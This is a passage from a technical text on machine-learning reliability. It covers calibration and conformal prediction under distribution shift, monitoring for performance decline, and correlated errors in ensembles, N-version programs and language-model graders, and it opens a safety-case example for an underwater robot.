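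Ortiz concludes that confidence doesn't track the available evidence, but calibration requires confidence to track accuracy, not the number of frames. Accuracy also fell only a little. The error rate among the answers rose by about four points, from 23.6% to 27.4%, while stated confidence fell by three. Abstention also still worked. With a threshold of 0.71, the error rate among accepted answers was 9% in both conditions, and the model answered fewer questions. A test with frames from only the first half of each video supports Ortiz's view better. Accuracy fell by five points, from 82.4% to 77.3%, while the average probability of the chosen answer fell by only one point.

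### From 2019 to newer image models

Until 2019, researchers mostly tested calibration on data that resembled the training data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison on data that differed from the training data. They tested ordinary networks, networks with temperature scaling (dividing the raw scores by one fitted number), ensembles of ten networks, and several approximate Bayesian methods. They distorted images in 16 ways, each at five strengths, and also ran tests on text and advertisement clicks.

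Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as the data shifted further from the training data. Good calibration on familiar data usually didn't carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling worked well for small shifts, but its error grew quickly as the shifts became larger, and on the advertising data it gave a worse Brier score than no correction at all. Ensembles were the most robust on most tests, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Making a single network larger did not help under medium or strong shifts.

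Newer image models seem to contradict this. Hekler and colleagues found that recent models were underconfident on ImageNet, and also tested them on ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected using the original procedure. ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the three newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the three older ones.

The newer models were less accurate on the new photographs too. They had been underconfident, but their accuracy fell by more than their confidence, which closed the gap between the two. A low ECE after a shift can therefore result from two errors that cancel. When Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the architectures on pictures of skin lesions and then corrupted the pictures, ECE rose along with the error rate for all four. They attribute the difference to how the ImageNet versions were trained, especially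 on huge numbers of similar images, rather than to the architectures.

### 420 models under eight real shifts

Results on synthetic distortions don't always hold for real changes. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models for eight tasks in which the test images came from a different source than the training images. Four tasks used medical images: mammograms from other scanners, chest X-rays and retinal photographs from other places and populations, and tissue slides with different staining. The others included images from wildlife cameras in new locations and a move from photographs to other kinds of picture.

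Models built from a *foundation model* (a large model pretrained on a broad collection of images) were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, whichever correction the researchers applied afterwards. A further test indicated that the benefit came from pretraining rather than model size.

Changes to the training objective mattered less. For models trained from scratch, combining two techniques that discourage extreme confidence gave the lowest uncorrected ECE on seven of the eight tasks and halved the error on two of them. Once the researchers also corrected the finished models, no objective was consistently better than the ordinary one.

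Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, unrelated to the tasks, to the data they used to fit the calibration correction, about one for every ten ordinary images. Surprisingly, this improved calibration under shift for single models on all eight tasks, even mammography. Plain temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifted data.

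However, the textures often worsened calibration on familiar images, presumably because examples with no right answer push the correction towards lower confidence everywhere. This reduces overconfidence, but it makes a model underconfident where its confidence was already about right. A hospital that expects its own scans to stay much the same might reasonably choose not to use the textures.

Averaging the probabilities of three models improved calibration on both familiar and shifted images. Adding textures often made calibration worse for these ensembles. The best results overall came from fine-tuning foundation models for the task, correcting each with ordinary temperature scaling, and then averaging their probabilities.

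Correcting each member before averaging always gave a lower ECE on shifted images than correcting the average, but on familiar images correcting the average gave a lower ECE for five of the eight tasks. Roschewitz and colleagues give no reason, but the arithmetic of averaging may explain the difference.

Suppose one member of an ensemble gives 90% to "cyclist" and 10% to "pedestrian", and another gives 30% and 70%. The members' top answers have an average confidence of 80%, but averaging their predictions gives 60% and 40%, so the ensemble's top answer has a confidence of only 60%. Averaging never raises this confidence, and lowers it when the members' top answers differ. Now suppose each member is calibrated on familiar data, with an accuracy and an average confidence of 80%. The ensemble's average confidence is then at most 80%, but its accuracy is usually higher than the members', say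 84%, so it is underconfident on that data.

Fitting a temperature after averaging would remove this underconfidence. Fitting the temperatures before averaging leaves it in place, and when a shift makes models overconfident, the underconfidence offsets part of that error. This would explain both parts of the result, though nobody seems to have tested it directly.

### Why corrections fail after a shift

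In one study of satellite images, a correction achieved nothing. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models and Their Sensitivity to Distribution Shifts*, kept 16 image models fixed and trained a simple classifier on top of each for four land-use and scene datasets. They then added five levels of synthetic cloud to the images.

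On clear images the models were well calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.04. At the third cloud level, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. The models pretrained on satellite or aerial images had an ECE of 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with it. For models pretrained on everyday photographs, the figures were 0.241 and 0.251.

Lehmann and colleagues fitted each temperature on 400 clear images. The models were already nearly calibrated on those images, so the fitted temperatures were presumably close to 1. The clear images gave no information about how often the models would be wrong under cloud.

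The same limit applies to any correction fitted only on familiar data. A model could produce the same scores in two future settings but be right on 80% of inputs in one and 60% in the other. The two settings need different corrections, but fitting on the same familiar data gives the same correction for both, so it can be right for at most one.

Temperature scaling can also make calibration worse. Suppose a model is right on 86% of familiar images with an average confidence of 77%, so developers fit a temperature below 1, which raises its average confidence to 86%. On badly corrupted images, the model might be right half the time, with an average confidence of 55% before the correction and 65% after it, so the gap between confidence and accuracy triples from 5 percentage points to 15. Hekler and colleagues found this pattern in EVA, one of the newer, underconfident models. At the two strongest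 levels of corruption, temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 and 0.034, and the three more flexible corrections they tried also raised it.

Language models can show the same reversal. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compares two versions of a learned correction. One had a low ECE on familiar questions but did worse than the raw token probabilities when the mathematics questions changed. The other did better than the raw probabilities when the language changed, with an ECE of 0.08 compared with 0.14.

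More cautious methods improved calibration in some conditions but worsened it in others. Lehmann and colleagues replaced the simple classifier with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that produces its own estimate of uncertainty. This roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images. Averaging five classifiers helped somewhat at the third level, but for one satellite model it made calibration worse at the fifth. All five classifiers received the same features from the same fixed model, which probably limited how much they could disagree.

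The ranking of the 16 models by calibration on clear images also had almost no relation to their ranking under cloud (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order), so clear images were a poor guide to which model to choose. Under the strongest corruptions, abstaining on the 10% of images with the lowest confidence hardly improved accuracy on the rest, because many of the errors had high confidence.

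These clouds were synthetic, and at the fifth level they covered the entire image. Low accuracy is expected when the land is hidden, but most of these models also failed to assign low confidence to such images.

### Prediction intervals outside the training range

Conformal prediction guarantees that its answers contain the truth with a chosen frequency, provided the calibration examples and new inputs are exchangeable. Suppose a model predicts the strength of concrete, and 95% of its errors on specimens up to 28 days old are below 5 megapascals. The simplest version of the method then gives an interval that extends 5 megapascals on each side of every prediction. If the errors on year-old concrete are three times as large, the interval stays the same width and often misses the true strength.

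*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 ways of producing 95% intervals on seven engineering datasets, including this concrete problem. On familiar data, the four conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of the true values on every dataset. Under severe shifts, average coverage ranged from 40% to 75% for the 11 methods that always give an interval, so their miss rates were five to twelve times the intended 5%, and no method was consistently better than the others.

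The methods failed for different reasons. Models built from decision trees predict a constant beyond the last value at which they split the training data, so their intervals stop widening there. Gaussian processes do widen their intervals, but how much depends on a choice made before anyone has seen the new data. Some reached full coverage with intervals twice as wide as the quantity's whole range, too wide to be of any use to an engineer. Careful tuning on familiar data didn't help either, because the gains there were almost unrelated to gains under severe shift.

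The twelfth method, weighted conformal prediction, gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. If there are too few of these, it returns an infinite interval, which amounts to abstaining. It did so for 98% of inputs on the five datasets where the new values lay outside the training range. Abstaining is sensible in that case, but it leaves the engineer without a prediction. When the relation between input and outcome changes, the inputs still resemble the calibration examples, so the method gives a finite interval with a guarantee that no longer applies.

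The drop was even larger in a test of five kidney-disease models. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) calibrated the models to 90% coverage and then applied them to a second group of patients, where coverage fell from 80–98% to 21–25%. Picking one of the two possible answers at random would have covered about half the patients, so a result this low suggests that the two groups differed systematically, and not just that the second group had harder cases.

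*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined tasks affected by COVID-19. Where coverage collapsed, the distance between the old and new distributions of conformal scores was 0.68 to 0.96, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. A cutoff set from the old scores is of little use after a shift that large.

Unlabelled data from the new setting can help correct for some of the effects of a shift. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) had the model label the new inputs and recalibrated on those labels. Coverage fell less, but the prediction sets grew, and the theoretical guarantee requires a limit on the size of the shift. Average coverage can also stay on target after a shift even when coverage is too low for some inputs. In simulations in *Audited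 Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026), a tenth of the new samples had less predictable labels, and standard conformal prediction still covered 90% overall but fell short on the hard cases.

### Noticing the decline in use

The most dependable way to detect a decline is to label a random sample of recent inputs and count the model's errors. With 400 labelled cases, an accuracy of 80% can be estimated to within about four percentage points. This method works for every kind of shift, but the labels can be hard to get. A screening programme may not learn for years which patients were ill, and doctors usually don't perform biopsies on people who seem healthy. Developers therefore also use methods that need no labels, each of which relies on an assumption about what has changed.

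*Input-drift tests* compare recent inputs with a reference set, for example by checking whether average brightness or patient age has changed. They work only if the changes that harm the model appear in the quantities they monitor. With enough data, they also flag differences too small to matter. More seriously, the relation between inputs and outcomes can change while the inputs stay in their usual range. One of Lawal and colleagues' datasets came from an air-quality sensor on an Italian street. Almost none of its winter readings fell outside the earlier range on any single measurement, but cold weather and ageing had altered how the sensor's signal related to carbon monoxide. A check for out-of-range values would have passed nearly all of these readings. A more sensitive test might have detected the colder weather, but not how wrong the predictions had become.

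*Out-of-distribution detection*, such as SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images, examines inputs one at a time. It works only if the detector's measure can distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. The simplest measure is the model's own confidence, which can fail badly. When Ovadia and colleagues tested networks trained on handwritten digits with pictures from an entirely different dataset, most methods still produced highly confident answers. Lehmann and colleagues suggest using the model's internal representation of the image instead. In their tests, however, the representations of satellite models changed less under corruption than those of other models, even though the satellite models were no more accurate. A detector based on those representations might therefore also miss many unfamiliar inputs.

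Some monitors try to predict individual errors. SelfChecker, for example, raises an alarm when most of a network's selected inner layers point to an answer other than the network's final one. Its developers reported alarms on 61% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones. Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (*Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, 2024) had trouble reproducing SelfChecker's results and those of another monitor, and more trouble running the two on new data. They also note that such monitors are mainly suited to inputs that resemble the training data, which limits their use for detecting a shift.

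*Label-free accuracy estimation* estimates a model's accuracy on new data without labels. If a model is calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy, so developers can average its confidence on recent inputs. This assumes that the model is still calibrated after the shift. For the satellite models under cloud, the estimate would have been roughly 40 percentage points too high. A refinement, average thresholded confidence, uses labelled data from familiar conditions to set a confidence threshold so that the share of inputs above it equals the model's accuracy on that data. The estimate for new data is the share of inputs above the same threshold. In a test with cardiac images in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), average confidence missed the true accuracy by 15.1 percentage points on average, and the thresholded version by 3.2. The refinement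 still assumes that predictions above the threshold are correct as often as before. According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), Guillory and colleagues found that confidence-based estimates get worse under natural shifts.

Some methods also use the expected mix of outcomes. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) describes one that uses the class proportions in the training data as its reference. Most of its error-rate estimates were within 0.1 of the true rate, and it was more stable than a simpler method when the detector's predictions drifted. If the real proportions change, as in the screening programme, the reference is wrong.

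Developers can also estimate a network's error rate by training two copies from different random starting points and counting how often they disagree on new inputs. Jiang and colleagues showed in 2022 that the disagreement rate matches the error rate if an ensemble of such copies is calibrated. In that case, the correct answers vary across similar inputs just as a copy's answers do, so two copies disagree with each other as often as one copy disagrees with the correct answers. The estimate fails when the copies make the same mistakes. If two detectors trained on images without snow both classified every snow-covered pedestrian as background, their estimated error rate on those pedestrians would be zero.

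### A sepsis model in Michigan

Hundreds of American hospitals have used a model from Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Wong and colleagues published an external validation in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, based on about 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Epic had reported an AUROC (0.5 is chance) between 0.76 and 0.83, but in Michigan it was 0.63. At the threshold the hospital used, the model produced alerts for 18% of stays and still missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. About one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis.

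A different base rate alone can't explain this, because it would have left the AUROC unchanged. Different definitions of sepsis were probably part of the reason. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, while Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Whichever definition is better, the hospital needed to know how the model performed on its own patients, and Epic's figure was a poor guide to that.

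Finlayson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the same hospital had switched the model off in April 2020, because the pandemic had changed its patient population and the model was producing spurious alerts. In 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, adopted a more standard definition of sepsis and begun advising hospitals to train it on their own data before using it on patients.

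## Ensembles and backup models: when several are safer than one

Averaging the probabilities of several models gives a better estimate than using one model, as the ensembles in the previous section did. Voting among models, or keeping a second one as a backup, can give the system a correct output even when one model fails. Both approaches work best when the models make different mistakes, but models often make the same ones.

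### What averaging gains

Suppose $M$ models give the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$ for an event, and $\bar{p}$ is their average. If $y$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

$$(\bar{p}-y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (p_i-y)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (p_i-\bar{p})^2$$

The left side is the ensemble's penalty under the Brier score. The first term on the right is the members' average penalty, and the second measures how much they disagree. An ensemble therefore never scores worse than its members' average, and its improvement over that average equals the disagreement term. It can still score worse than its best member. For example, if a pedestrian is present and two detectors output 90% and 50%, their penalties are 0.01 and 0.25, and the ensemble's is 0.09.

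The average of calibrated models also tends to be underconfident. The previous section showed this for members whose top answers differ, but it happens even when they agree. Suppose half of the objects that the radar flags are pedestrians, and two calibrated detectors each output either 80% or 20%. If their errors are independent, both output 80% for 64% of the pedestrians and for 4% of the other objects. When both output 80%, the chance of a pedestrian is therefore 64/68, or 94%, but the average is still 80%.

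The average is too low because each detector uses evidence that the other lacks, and averaging doesn't add the evidence together. If the second detector were an exact copy of the first, 80% would be right. The correct confidence depends on how much the detectors' evidence overlaps, which the two outputs alone don't show.

Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that an average of calibrated forecasts is always miscalibrated if the forecasts differ. The main step is short. For a calibrated model, the covariance between its probability and the outcome equals the variance of its probability. The slope of the outcome against the ensemble's probability is therefore

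$$\frac{\text{Cov}(Y,\bar{p})}{\text{Var}(\bar{p})} = \frac{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \text{Var}(p_i)}{\text{Var}(\bar{p})}$$

Averaging reduces variance whenever the members differ, so this value is greater than 1. In the example it is about 1.47, so each percentage point in the ensemble's output corresponds to about one and a half points in the actual frequency.

### Reading disagreement as uncertainty

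An ensemble can output 50% because both members output 50%, or because one outputs 95% and the other 5%. Engineers can separate the two cases by splitting the ensemble's uncertainty:

$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (p_i-\bar{p})^2$$

The total is 0.25 in both cases. When both members output 50%, all of it is in the first term, which suggests that the image is ambiguous, perhaps because of fog. When they output 95% and 5%, the first term is 0.05 and the second is 0.20. Each member is confident, but they have learned different things, probably because the training data contained few images like this one. Researchers call the first term aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. More training examples should reduce epistemic uncertainty but won't reduce the ambiguity of a foggy image.

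Low disagreement is much harder to interpret, because members that share a mistake also agree. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured how much error language models share. They gave 15 open models 529 Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up, and collected about 2.5 million answers.

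Teams of thirty agents, all running the same model, had a median of only 1.7% less error than a single agent. If the answers had been scattered independently around the truth, the reduction would have been at least 74%. The agents' errors on a given question did scatter independently, but around the wrong value. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two agents' errors across all questions, a team of $N$ agents is worth

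$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With the median correlation of 0.906, thirty agents are worth about 1.1. Agents running different models had a correlation of 0.59, so thirty of them would be worth about 1.7. No mixture of models did better than a team running the most accurate one.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the agents see each other's answers and revise their own. The spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but the shared error hardly changed. Agreement among agents that have seen each other's answers is therefore poor evidence that they are right. The models were small, mostly below 15 billion parameters, and ran without extended reasoning, so larger ones may share less error.

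### Votes and backups

The rule for combining yes-or-no outputs determines which errors the system makes. Borg and colleagues allow the SMIRK detector to miss up to 7% of nearby pedestrians per image and to raise a false alarm in up to 0.1% of images. Suppose several detectors just meet both limits and fail independently.

| Rule for braking | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 7% | 0.1% |
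| Either of two detectors | 0.49% | 0.2% |
| Both of two detectors | 13.5% | 0.0001% |
| At least two of three detectors | 1.4% | 0.0003% |

Using the second detector as a backup for the first greatly reduces misses but doubles the false alarms. Requiring both to agree has the opposite effect. Adding a third detector and taking the majority vote reduces both kinds of error.

A backup of this kind also needs an action that is right whenever either model triggers it. If two models answer a legal question differently and one is correct, that helps only if someone can tell which one.

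### Inputs that are hard for every model

The percentages in the table assume that the detectors fail independently. The NASA memorandum *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models what happens when failures in separately written programs are not independent. The model applies equally to trained networks.

Write $\theta(x)$ for the difficulty of input $x$, meaning the probability that a model produced by a given development process fails on it. Suppose two teams follow the same process without any contact. On input $x$, both models fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$, because neither team's mistakes influence the other's. Averaging over the operational profile gives

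$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta(X)^2] = p^2 + \text{Var}(\theta(X))$$

where $p$ is the average failure rate. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. In every other case the two models fail together more often than $p^2$, even though the teams never spoke.

Suppose each model fails on 1% of inputs. Of all inputs, 2% are hard, such as people in dark clothing on unlit roads, and each model fails on 40% of those. The hard inputs account for 0.8 of the 1 percentage point, so the failure rate on the other 98% is only about 0.2%. The two models fail together on

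$$0.02 \times 0.4^2 + 0.98 \times 0.002^2 \approx 0.0032$$

of inputs, or 0.32%. Independence would predict 0.01%, so joint failures are 32 times as common as someone would expect from multiplying the two failure rates.

| Arrangement | If failures were independent | With hard inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1% | 1% |
| Backup pair, fails if both fail | 0.01% | 0.32% |
| Majority of three | 0.03% | 0.71% |

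The backup still prevents about two thirds of the failures, and the majority vote prevents less than a third. More voters would help, because most models get each hard input right. If each model failed on 60% of the hard inputs, a majority vote of three would fail on 65% of them, and a vote of many more models would fail on nearly all of them.

### Deliberately different designs

Separate teams that use the same data and methods will tend to find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to cover two different development processes, a step that *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014), a survey, describes as a refinement of Eckhardt and Lee's work. If process A has difficulty $\theta_A$ and average failure rate $p_A$, and likewise for B, then

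$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \text{Cov}(\theta_A(X),\theta_B(X))$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose the second model in the example also has 2% hard inputs, but none of them is hard for the first model. The two models then fail together on only 0.004% of inputs, less than half of what independence predicts. If half of each model's hard inputs are also hard for the other, they fail together on 0.16% of inputs, 16 times what independence predicts. A partial overlap therefore removes most of the benefit.

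In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026), Almeida, Gashi and colleagues tested both models on short programs. They took thousands of solutions that people had submitted to a programming website before language models were common, and generated thousands more with 14 language models. They then calculated the factor by which a backup pair reduces the average failure rate.

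| Task | Average failure rate | Two human programs | Two generated programs | One of each | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors | 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

On both tasks, the best pair combined a human-written program with one from a language model. About three quarters of the test cases in the first task were hard for people. Human-written programs failed on these cases about 43% of the time, while programs from commercial language models failed only about 2.5% of the time. Some mixed pairs on this task were more reliable than they would have been if their failures were independent, which Littlewood and Miller's formula allows. On the second task, the improvement was large but far smaller than independence would predict. Almeida and colleagues warn that estimates at such low failure rates are fragile,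 because a single remaining fault can dominate them.

### Knight and Leveson, and a repetition with coding agents

In 1978, Chen and Avižienis proposed *N-version programming*, which means running separately written programs and taking a vote on their outputs. The strongest argument for its reliability assumed that the programs fail independently, and in 1986 Knight and Leveson published an experiment that tested this assumption.

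In one experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without talking to each other. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. The versions were individually very reliable, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

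In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They gave the original specification to 23 language models running in five coding tools. Each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, and 48 of the resulting 69 versions passed the 200 tests. On a million random inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

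Nearly all of these joint failures seem to come from one mistake. Part of the specification requires a check of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several tools. Each language had 419 inputs on which at least two of its versions failed.

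Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues took a majority vote in each of the 17,296 possible groups of three versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single versions.

Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad version, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of all single-version failures. Without it, single versions would average about 173 failures. Voting can't remove the shared mistake, because a group that contains two versions with the wrong circle still fails on all 419 inputs. The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 versions having this fault. If so, groups without the very bad version would average about 136 failures, only about a fifth fewer than single versions.

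A team that can't tell which of its versions is bad therefore has a good reason to combine their outputs by voting, but it can't multiply the versions' failure rates to claim that the voting system almost never fails.

### Language models with the same wrong answers

Language models learn from heavily overlapping text, so one would expect them to share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using published answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

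Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and, where they had the data, architecture. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of this agreement. When the key is wrong, two models that give the true answer are counted as making the same error, and such questions make up a larger share of an accurate model's apparent errors.

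In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and compared which tests each program failed. Programs from different models failed the same tests much more often than chance would predict, but the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of the others.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and checked whether the wrong answers matched, while Nogueira and colleagues checked whether the programs failed on the same tests. Matching wrong answers and shared failures both weaken a majority vote, but only shared failures weaken a backup that works if either model is right.

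In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) had 15 models vote on 305 multiple-choice questions. The vote was right on 84.3% of them, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

The comparison with the best model partly reflects how uneven the group was, since the weakest model got only 57.7% of the questions right. The average member scored about 75%, so the vote was still clearly better than a model picked at random. Weak members alone don't explain the result, because the vote would have been right on about 99% of the questions if the 15 models had made independent errors.

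Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the group "knows" the answer. That figure is weak evidence, because if fifteen people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

Adding more models can't fully solve the problem. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, model each error as partly due to a factor that all models share. If every model has error rate $\epsilon$ and the correlation between the models' underlying scores is $\rho$, the error rate of an unlimited number of models approaches

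$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\epsilon)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an error rate of 20% and a correlation of 0.5, the limit is about 12%. The formula covers yes-or-no questions and assumes that all pairs of models are equally correlated. Turkmen and colleagues also prove that picking the most accurate models is the best choice when errors are independent. When they aren't, a less accurate model that makes different mistakes can be worth more.

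Shared errors also matter when different organisations each use a model. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. Around 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if firms ranked applicants at random. Some of them were presumably poor matches for the job, so not all of these rejections were errors, but applying to more firms helps much less when the firms' models make the same mistakes.

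### One model grading or checking another

Developers often use one language model to grade another because human graders are slow and expensive. If the grader uses its own answers as the answer key, it will mark a wrong answer correct when both models make the same mistake.

Suppose the grader is right on 70% of questions. A weak model is right on 50%, all of which the grader also gets right. Both are wrong on 30%, and if they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those questions, the grader marks another 18% as correct, so the weak model scores 68%. A strong model is right on 90%, including every question the grader gets right. The grader marks those 70% as correct, plus 6% where both give the same wrong answer, so the strong model scores 76%. The measured gap between the models is 8 percentage points, although the real gap is 40.

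Kim and colleagues found on both leaderboards that graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or with the same architecture, and underrated more accurate ones. The researchers recommend checking each pairing of grader and model against questions with known answers.

Giving the grader an expert's reference answer should reduce the problem, since the grader no longer has to supply the correct answer. Manrique and colleagues did this for written legal answers, and their model-based rankings closely matched those of human experts who didn't know which model had written each answer (rank correlation above 0.88). Even when the ranking is correct, though, the scores can all be too high or all too low.

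A similar problem affects a model that checks another's work before the system acts on it. In the example with hard inputs, suppose a second model checks the first by solving the same input itself. It fails on 1% of all inputs, so it seems to be an excellent checker. But among the inputs where the first model fails, it fails on

$$\frac{0.0032}{0.01} = 32\%$$

A checker's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many errors it will catch. Developers need to test the checker on errors the first model makes, rather than on errors inserted on purpose, which may be easier to spot.

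### What to measure for an ensemble

Average accuracy doesn't show whether the members of an ensemble make errors on the same inputs. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) proposes two measures for systems that combine several object detectors. *Coverage* is roughly the share of objects that at least one detector handles correctly, and *certainty* is the share that all of them handle correctly. The share handled correctly by any vote should lie between the two.

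In tests on images from a driving simulator, a single detector scored 0.81 for both coverage and certainty. With five different detectors, coverage rose to 0.96 and certainty fell to 0.63. Running one detector on images from five cameras gave a coverage of 0.90 and a certainty of 0.69. Combining detectors with similar designs raised coverage less than combining detectors with different designs.

Coverage is only an upper limit, and actual votes fell far short of it. In the five-detector experiment, the best vote combined four detectors and scored 0.609 on a standard detection metric, compared with 0.588 for the best single detector. Adding cameras lowered the score under every voting rule, partly because the researchers scored all cameras on the objects visible from the central one. As with the legal questions, even when some detector is right, the system still has to identify which one.

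*Redundancy effectiveness*, the measure that Nogueira and colleagues use, compares the gain from a vote with the gain that independent failures would have given:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{R_{\text{vote}}-R_{\text{single}}}{R_{\text{independent}}-R_{\text{single}}}$$

Here $R$ is the share of tasks done correctly, measured for the vote, for the average member, and for a hypothetical vote whose members fail independently. For programs written by language models, effectiveness was 0.43 with three programs and 0.44 with five, but below 0.3 when all the programs came from the same model. Using different programming languages helped a little, and changing the prompt made very little difference. Applying the formula to the Colombian legal questions gives about 0.4.

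An ensemble can be reasonably effective and still be no better than its best member. In the programming study, the most reliable pair of models solved 97% of problems, while one of the two solved 98% alone. Buyers therefore need the best member's score as well as the ensemble's.

Effectiveness is also a poor guide to rare failures. The backup pair in the hard-input example has an effectiveness of 0.69, although its members fail together 32 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Effectiveness is useful for deciding whether a second model is worth adding, but a safety claim depends on the rate of joint failure. For votes among several models, *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) similarly proposes measuring how much of the vote can land on a single wrong answer, instead of counting how many different models or companies take part.

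Testers have to measure joint failures on the operational profile, because the result depends on how common the hard inputs are. The million inputs in the coding experiment were uniformly random, but real radar tracks might produce long, flat triangles much more or much less often. Ordinary test cases can also make an ensemble look better than it is. Nogueira and colleagues found that failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed. Faults outside the models, such as mud that covers two cameras at once, add further joint failures, which are the subject of the next section.

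Measuring joint failures takes as much testing as measuring any other rare event. Suppose a carmaker runs two detectors on the same 3,000 encounters with pedestrians and neither fails. By the rule of three, each has a failure rate of at most about 1 in 1,000. If their failures are independent, the carmaker can multiply the two rates and conclude that both detectors fail together at most about once in a million encounters. Without that assumption, the carmaker can rely only on the absence of joint failures in 3,000 encounters, which gives the pair the same limit of about 1 in 1,000 as each detector alone.

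## Turning component measurements into a claim about the system

A carmaker that knows how often its detectors fail, alone and together, still has to work out how often the car will hit someone. Safety engineers usually start with a possible accident. They trace which failures could cause it, set a limit on how often it may happen, and derive from that how reliable each component must be. Then they measure the components and argue that the whole system meets the target. Dong and colleagues followed these steps for a small underwater robot in a simulator, and their example shows where the numbers come from and which are still missing.

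### From a harm to its causes

The robot follows a route through a tank, recognises objects such as pipes and gas canisters, inspects them and returns to a docking cage. Such robots work close to oil rigs and wind turbines, where a collision is expensive. Dong and colleagues therefore began by listing what the robot must do, including keeping a safe distance from whatever it inspects.

To find out how it could fail to do so, they used a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. A team of specialists applies a fixed list of guide words, such as "no value", "wrong value" and "too late", to every flow in the design. For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it and what would happen next. In the flow from the object detector to the path planner, "wrong value" means the detector has misclassified something. The robot might then navigate erratically,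 come too close to an object or hit it.

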